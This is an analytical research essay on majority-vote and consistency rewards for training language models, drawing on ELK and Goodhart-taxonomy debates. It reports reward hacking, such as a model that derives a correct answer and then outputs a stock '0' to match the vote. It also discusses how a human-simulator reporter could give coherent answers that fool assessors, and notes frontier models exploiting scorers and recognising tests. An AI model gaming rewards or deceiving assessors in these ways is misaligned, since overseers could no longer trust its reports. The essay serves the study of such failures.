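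### The same direction, a different result

On MATH-500, training with majority voting raised single-answer accuracy about 90% as much as training with the gold reward, but raised the accuracy of a vote among 64 samples only about a quarter as much. Vote accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority voting and to 84.5% with the gold reward. By this measure, the model trained with majority voting mostly learned to give its usual answer more reliably, and only the gold reward made the usual answer correct much more often.

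Part of the shared direction may have little to do with mathematics. At the start, a third of the model's responses had no readable final answer. Both rewards give these responses no credit, so both train the model to give a readable final answer. This would raise single-answer accuracy more than majority accuracy, since unreadable responses don't count in a vote. Wilson and colleagues also note that Qwen models can improve under rewards unrelated to correctness, and they ran full training only on a Qwen model.

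Small errors can also accumulate over many updates. Between steps 3 and 11, the average cosine between the errors of different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the gold updates. The errors therefore added up slightly faster than they would by chance, but much more slowly than the gold signal. The runs lasted only 26 steps, or 6,656 questions, which is about where accuracy peaked in Shafayat and colleagues' long run on DAPO, so the measurements can't detect an extremal failure that sets in later.

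The gradient measurements complicate the case for fixed targets, which kept Shafayat and colleagues' training stable. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabeled the current model's responses with the original model's majority answers. These old labels were nearly as accurate as labels from the current model's majority answers (33% correct versus 35%), but they gave only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for the current labels. Current labels thus give a better update at each step, but they also let the model change its own targets.

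### When the same questions come back

Wilson and colleagues trained for less than one full pass through their 29,000 problems, so new questions kept diluting the old errors. Test-time training on a few dozen questions repeats the same ones at every step, so a wrong majority answer can earn the reward again and again, with no new questions to offset it.

*The Race Is Decided Early!* also predicts, before training, which answer will win on each question. It measures the gap between the two main candidates as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a tie is zero. Each vote widens the gap on average, but chance can widen or narrow it, which matters most early on, while the gap is small.

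In the simplest version, where every answer has its own parameters, the runner-up wins with about the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

initial gap / (σ√η).

Here η is the size of each update and σ measures the accumulated randomness of the votes. Suppose the leader starts at 41%, the runner-up at 39% and a third answer at 20%, with eight samples per vote. The gap is ln(41/39) = 0.05, and σ is about 0.46. With η = 0.1, the runner-up wins about 37% of the time. If the two start at 45% and 35%, the runner-up wins about 4% of the time. Lowering η to 0.01 reduces the runner-up's chance in the 41–39 case to 14%.

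This simple version failed badly in real models. It fit the results only if the updates were assumed to be 12 to 40 times larger than they actually were. In a neural network, lowering the probability of a third answer also changes the other two, often unequally. The full prediction therefore measures these effects before training and simulates the race with them held constant.

The test used three small Qwen and Llama models, with 500 ten-option multiple-choice questions for each. Most runs trained the model on a single question until one option reached 95%. All predictions were fixed before training. On 2,002 runs of one Qwen model, under settings not used to develop the test, the predictions of whether the initially leading option would win had a Brier score of 0.149. A standard statistical model scored about 0.075 worse, even though it was fitted to the results. The predictions ranked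 the runs well, but their probabilities failed the study's calibration test.

Among questions where the most common answer was wrong and the second most common was right, the right answer won only 19% of runs with four samples per vote, 15% with eight and 12% with 32. The simulation had predicted 19%, 15% and 11%.

When questions were trained together in sets of 64, the initial leader won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when the same questions were trained alone. Questions in a set also ended on the same letter slightly more often than questions trained separately. Because the letter is unrelated to the content, this is a small error with a common direction. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the collapse of whole runs to such influence between questions and derives a threshold size for the set. This fits the earlier finding that training was stable on 128 problems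 but not on 512.

These experiments differ greatly from ordinary reasoning problems, because the models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning, and training updated only small added sets of parameters. Longer responses give a model more ways to change its answer, so lock-in may be less rigid when models write out their reasoning.

### Noise or a shared misconception

Errors that point in unrelated directions behave like the noise in regressional Goodhart. They slow training, but the expected update still improves accuracy. As with other noise, the usual remedy is to average over more independent questions.

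Averaging preserves shared errors, however. A model that believes a popular misconception may apply it to hundreds of related questions, and rewarding the majority answers would strengthen that belief each time. This is a causal failure, because training raises agreement by reinforcing the mistake. Wrong answers shared by different models suggest that such misconceptions exist, but they don't show whether one model's errors on different questions push its parameters in the same direction.

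Wrong majorities are especially harmful on questions with only two possible answers. All wrong responses to such a question give the same answer, so when that answer wins the majority, the majority-vote reward is wrong for every response and the question's gradient is the exact opposite of the gold gradient. If all questions have equally strong gradients with the same average direction, a wrong majority on 30% of them leaves 40% of the gold update, as random flips at the same rate do. At 65%, the expected update is −30% of the gold update, and training makes the model less accurate.

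In Wilson and colleagues' mathematics runs, by contrast, about 65% of majority answers were wrong, but the update still pointed toward higher accuracy. Mathematics problems also have many possible wrong answers, which helps because only the most common one can earn a reward. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to do worse on questions where many people share a misconception, but they did not test this.

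## Optimizers that reach coherence without correctness

A model trained with a majority-vote reward can lose accuracy while still being able to work out the right answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes two responses from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science problems. The first problem is to find how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration. The model correctly calculates 68.4 grams, then gives 0 as its final answer. The second is to find the top speed of a wheel driven by a constant torque τ₀ against friction equal to k times its speed. The model correctly derives τ₀/k, then again answers 0.

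Both responses earn the full reward because all the other responses to the same problem also end in 0. According to Rahman and colleagues, the model now answers 0 to every problem. The reasoning stays sound, unlike the incoherent text at the end of the Self-Rewarded Training run.

*Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) describes a method in which a model answers the same question about an image and about an altered version with the same meaning. The model earns a consistency bonus only if its two answers agree and are both correct. This removes the incentive to give a stock answer, but it requires an answer key. If the key accepts only one form of each correct answer, two correct answers always agree, so the bonus adds nothing.

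### When weak supervision works

Rahman and colleagues studied when models can learn from rewards that are scarce, wrong or self-generated. They trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. For each model, they kept only problems it solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. Some runs used as few as eight problems. In others, they replaced some of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. In a third set, they discarded the correct answers and rewarded either agreement with the majority or the model's confidence in its own output.

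Majority voting worked reliably only for a Qwen model specialized in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse at mathematics even as its reward rose. Rewarding confidence led to collapse in every setting.

Wrong answers in the answer key did less harm. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the answers corrupted, while the Llama models deteriorated at 50%. The corrupted answers resemble wrong majority votes, since each is the model's most common wrong answer, but they don't change during training. This fits Shafayat and colleagues' finding that fixed targets are more stable. However, the standard runs lasted only 496 updates, and the majority-vote run on science collapsed after that point, so longer runs with corrupted answers might also have failed.

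The models whose training reward kept rising longest learned the most. Trained on eight mathematics problems, the specialized Qwen model took 302 steps to reach 99% of its highest reward, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 29.7 percentage points. The Llama model took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Rahman and colleagues conclude that models that reach full reward quickly are memorizing answers.

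Rahman and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o3 model to judge whether each response's reasoning supported its final answer. On mathematics, Llama often reached the right answer through reasoning that did not support it. To test whether this mattered, they first trained a Llama base model on written-out reasoning for 43,500 problems, then applied the weak rewards. The model then improved substantially under majority voting, but the same model trained on finished solutions to those problems did not. Extra pretraining on mathematical text increased the gains. This is better evidence than a comparison between Qwen and Llama because the researchers changed the model themselves. But they tested only one small model, and only in mathematics, and the written-out reasoning contained almost four times as much text as the finished solutions.

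Comparing the sucrose response's reasoning with its final answer would expose the contradiction between 68.4 grams and 0. A developer could also reward this kind of consistency. *CLARity* (2025) describes a training method that does so, and warns that models can learn to exploit this reward too. A very small checking model misses contradictions. One with about 7 billion parameters can find them, but may not know the subject well enough to tell real reasoning from a plausible shortcut. The method therefore first teaches the model being trained to discuss each answer option explicitly, which makes its reasoning easier to check.

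### Shortcut or strategy

Ordinary training can produce the behavior in the sucrose response, which looks deliberate because the model finds the right answer and then gives a different one. The majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer, so once 0 is the most common answer, training makes every response that ends in 0 more probable, even if its reasoning had reached the right answer.

Yang and colleagues call this kind of failure "consistency reward hacking", but as with the earlier collapses, the name doesn't establish that the failure is deliberate. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar failure in image generators that cover their pictures with huge lettering when the reward depends on rendering text. Explaining the lettering doesn't require assuming that the generator knows about the reward.

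A shortcut like this spreads because training rewards it when it happens to appear. In 1,200 steps of Shafayat and colleagues' training, the model produced 614,400 responses. A behavior that appears once in a million responses has a 46% chance of turning up in such a run, and one that appears once in a billion has a 0.06% chance. Training can also build up a rare behavior through similar ones that are more common, so the real chances may be higher. A strategy doesn't depend on chance in this way, because it starts with a model that represents the check and works out how to pass it.

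Telling the model that a teacher will mark its answer should also distinguish a shortcut from a strategy. A model that gives 0 out of habit should keep giving it, while one that gives 0 to win votes should switch to 68.4 grams. Rahman and colleagues don't report such a test, and the reasoning they print contains nothing about votes or other responses, so a shortcut is the simpler explanation on this evidence.

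Whether the 0 answers count as adversarial also depends on how that category is defined, which is disputed. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post about Garrabrant's original list, objects that adversarial Goodhart is too broad to be very useful and that its definition refers to agents, while the definitions of regressional and extremal Goodhart are statistical. This difference makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover every case. The author has come to accept the mixture because no single formalism seems to capture Goodhart's law, but still thinks the adversarial category needs dividing.

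The post suggests one way to divide incentive failures. In some, the highest reward goes to behavior nobody wanted. In others, the desired behavior earns the highest reward, but some steps toward it reduce the reward. For example, suppose people pay tax on their whole income, at 10% if they earn up to $50,000 and 15% if they earn more. Someone who earns $50,000 keeps $45,000, but someone who earns $50,001 keeps only about $42,500. Majority voting has both faults. A stock answer earns the maximum reward. Answering everything correctly would also earn the maximum, but on any question where the majority answer is wrong, the reward favors that wrong answer.

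In a reply to the post, Manheim said that his paper with Garrabrant describes adversarial Goodhart as less clear than the other forms. He also argued that failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures that arise from conflicting goals or poor coordination. On this view, the 0 answers can be a causal failure, like the teacher's changes to test scores, and they are also adversarial only if a conflicting goal produced them.

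Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, define adversarial failure more narrowly, as a model actively manipulating the proxy. They trained language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against reward models that imitated a larger one, whose scores they treated as the truth. They expected no adversarial failure because their models were too weak for it. The larger model did not exploit the reward model more than the smaller one, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Qwen2.5-3B falls between the two in size, though it is newer and trained on far more text.

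Their assumption made failure predictable. As optimization increased, the true score rose and then fell along a smooth curve. They chose a formula based on results from selecting the best of up to 1,000 responses, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. They warned that adversarial failure might break such trends once models became capable of it. If a model behaved well until it could fool the scorer, developers would see no early decline from which to predict the later one.

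### Answering as the assessor would

A more capable model could pass consistency checks without a stock answer. If it recognizes that two questions are related, it can make its answers compatible without making either one true. GPT-OSS-120B's answers were almost perfectly coherent when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events in one prompt, which shows how easy this is when the questions arrive together. In separate conversations, a model could still give compatible answers by following the same rule every time. A model can also avoid contradicting itself by hedging every answer or by standing by whatever it said first.

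One rule that works across conversations is to report what the assessor would believe. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine this possibility by imagining an AI system that predicts what cameras will show and a "reporter" that answers people's questions about what is really happening. People can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they know. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, this training might produce a "direct translator", which puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms, or a "human simulator", which gives the answers a person would infer from the same observations.

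The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to its original report, illustrates the difference with a diamond on a pedestal. A thief hacks the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there, then steals it. When the question is whether the diamond is on the pedestal, the direct translator outputs "no" and the human simulator outputs "yes." If nothing in the picture looks wrong, the assessor will agree with the human simulator.

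The human simulator's answers also fit together, because they all come from one person's beliefs, so they contradict each other only where those beliefs do. The probes that learned Alice's opinion raised a similar problem, but here the beliefs are the assessor's, so the assessor can't find the error using their own judgment.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu suggest comparing answers across different situations. Suppose two thefts involve almost the same actions and look almost the same on camera, but the tampering is obvious in only one. A human simulator will report tampering only in that one. An assessor who sees both answers might suspect that the reporter mentions tampering only when people can detect it.

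One of the prize-winning proposals develops this idea. In its example, a thief puts up a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. Raising the screen takes 1 second on the first attempt and half as long on each attempt after that. By the tenth attempt it takes about 2 milliseconds and happens entirely between two camera frames. A direct translator describes the ninth and tenth attempts in much the same way. A human simulator reports that the diamond is missing in each of the first nine attempts, then reports that it is there in the tenth. The proposal would penalize reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little.

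The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting "not" barely changes such a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter should change its answer abruptly. The check is invalid because it would penalize the reporter for this honest change.

### What a coherent falsehood costs

Even if no single check can expose a falsehood, many varied checks might make the falsehood harder to maintain than the truth. Christiano, Cotra and Xu make this argument for the case where assessors choose situations at random. A dishonest reporter would not know which other situations its answer has to agree with, and 40 yes-or-no details are enough to produce more than a trillion situations. An honest reporter only has to describe the situation it was asked about, so honesty might take the least computation.

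Consistency checks make a false claim hard to sustain only when many other claims depend on it. In the race with five runners, suppose a model claims that the last runner beat the winner. To keep all ten claims about who beat whom coherent, it must get at least three more wrong, one for each runner in between. With 100 runners, it would need 98 more false claims. But if it swaps two runners who finished next to each other, every other claim can stay true.

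A model that lies systematically avoids even this difficulty. It can report the finishing order in reverse, which takes only one rule however many runners there are. The human simulator has a similar advantage, since it doesn't need a new story for each question.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu also give two reasons to doubt that consistency checks are enough. First, they suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. In practice, people also rely on assumptions, such as a preference for simple explanations, to choose between consistent stories. Second, they suspect that cheating can take little computation, because the work needed to look consistent depends mostly on how people think, while the work of honest translation depends on how complicated the predictor is. Suppose fooling the assessors takes 10,000 steps of computation and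 an honest answer takes one step for each fact in the predictor's model. Honesty then takes a tenth as many steps as cheating with 1,000 facts, but a hundred times as many with a million. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check might still give honesty a large advantage.

One reply is that a dishonest reporter with a simplified model of the world can hide only the patterns that its model covers. Some forms of tampering that the predictor models would be missing from the simplified model, and these would leave strange correlations in the reporter's answers. To hide everything, the reporter would need a model about as detailed as the predictor's, and honest answers might then take no more computation than dishonest ones. This is a good argument against simple forms of cheating, but it only helps if the assessors notice the correlations and don't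 mistake them for an unfamiliar fact about the world.

Some proposals in the prize competition rewarded a reporter for answers that were useful to another AI system. A reporter could cheat by using arbitrary answers to uncertain questions as a code, so many proposals added consistency constraints to stop it from inventing those answers independently. The Alignment Research Center replied that some facts, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, have almost no connection to other questions. Assessors can leave out obviously irrelevant facts like that one, but where tampering is plausible, observation leaves many relevant facts open, including whether tampering took place. These facts are like the order of two neighboring runners in the race, which a model can change without contradicting anything else.

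Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary invent new checks, which would help against a model that has only learned to pass familiar ones. An adversary can find failures much more efficiently than random sampling, as Fluri and colleagues' evolutionary search did in chess. But no adversary can find a contradiction in a coherent set of answers. To expose a human simulator, the adversary would need valid checks that connect the assessor's beliefs with something the assessor has missed.

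The adversary's reward is also a proxy. An adversary rewarded for each apparent contradiction has an incentive to produce invalid checks, such as bad paraphrases. Someone would have to verify the checks, which is easy for negations but much harder for claims about how similar two complicated situations are.

### A judge trained for consistency

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, offer one of the closest practical tests. They asked language models to judge whether an assistant's response broke any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published rules for its models. A response that breaks one rule also breaks the full set, but models often found a violation when they saw a rule alone and none when they saw all 57 together. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that advice about giving melatonin to a child broke the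 rule against regulated advice, then found no violation of the full set.

Liao and colleagues used an adversary to reduce these contradictions. One program searched for situations in which the rules were ambiguous, and another revised the rules to make them clearer. With the two best revisions, 17.8% and 21.4% of new situations went from inconsistent to consistent, while 4.0% went the other way. However, the same model, Gemma-4-31B, invented the situations, revised the rules and judged the results, so the adversary probably missed some of the same problems as the judge. The process also changed only the rules, not the model, so it doesn't test whether adversarial checks prevent a model in training from gaming them.

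In a separate experiment, Liao and colleagues trained the model itself. They rewarded Gemma when its verdict on the full set of rules matched the verdict implied by the original model's separate judgments of each rule. They foresaw that Gemma might earn the reward by changing its verdicts on individual rules, and adjusted the KL penalty to discourage this. Inconsistency on new situations fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. They found no sign of gaming, since only 3.7% of verdicts on individual rules changed, compared with 36.4% of verdicts on the full set, and the model still used all three possible verdicts, "yes", "no" and "unsure". Using a frozen model for the targets also removed the incentive to change them, which had caused trouble in live majority voting.

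The experiment doesn't establish that the new verdicts are more accurate, because the rules have no agreed correct verdicts. Suppose the judge wrongly finds a violation of each rule 2% of the time, independently of the other rules. With 57 rules, it would wrongly find at least one violation in 68% of harmless responses. A judge trained to match its separate verdicts would flag most harmless responses, and its consistency score would improve. Liao and colleagues interpret the disagreement as leniency when the judge checks many rules together, but excessive strictness when it checks one rule at a time could explain some of it.

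Frontier models may be better at gaming a consistency check than the models in these experiments. By 2026, researchers had documented frontier models exploiting flaws in the programs that scored them, and had found that such models can sometimes recognize when they are being tested. Both abilities would help a model game a consistency check, but none of the consistency studies described so far documents a model doing so deliberately. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because few of those studies looked for it and almost none trained a model near the frontier.

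A study of human simulators would need information that the assessors lack. Researchers could give a model true facts about a situation, show its assessors only misleading evidence, and reward the model for consistency across many related questions. If its answers remained coherent and moved toward what the assessors believed, the reward would have favored reporting their beliefs over reporting the facts. To test whether the model did this deliberately, the researchers could vary whether it expected its answers to be compared.
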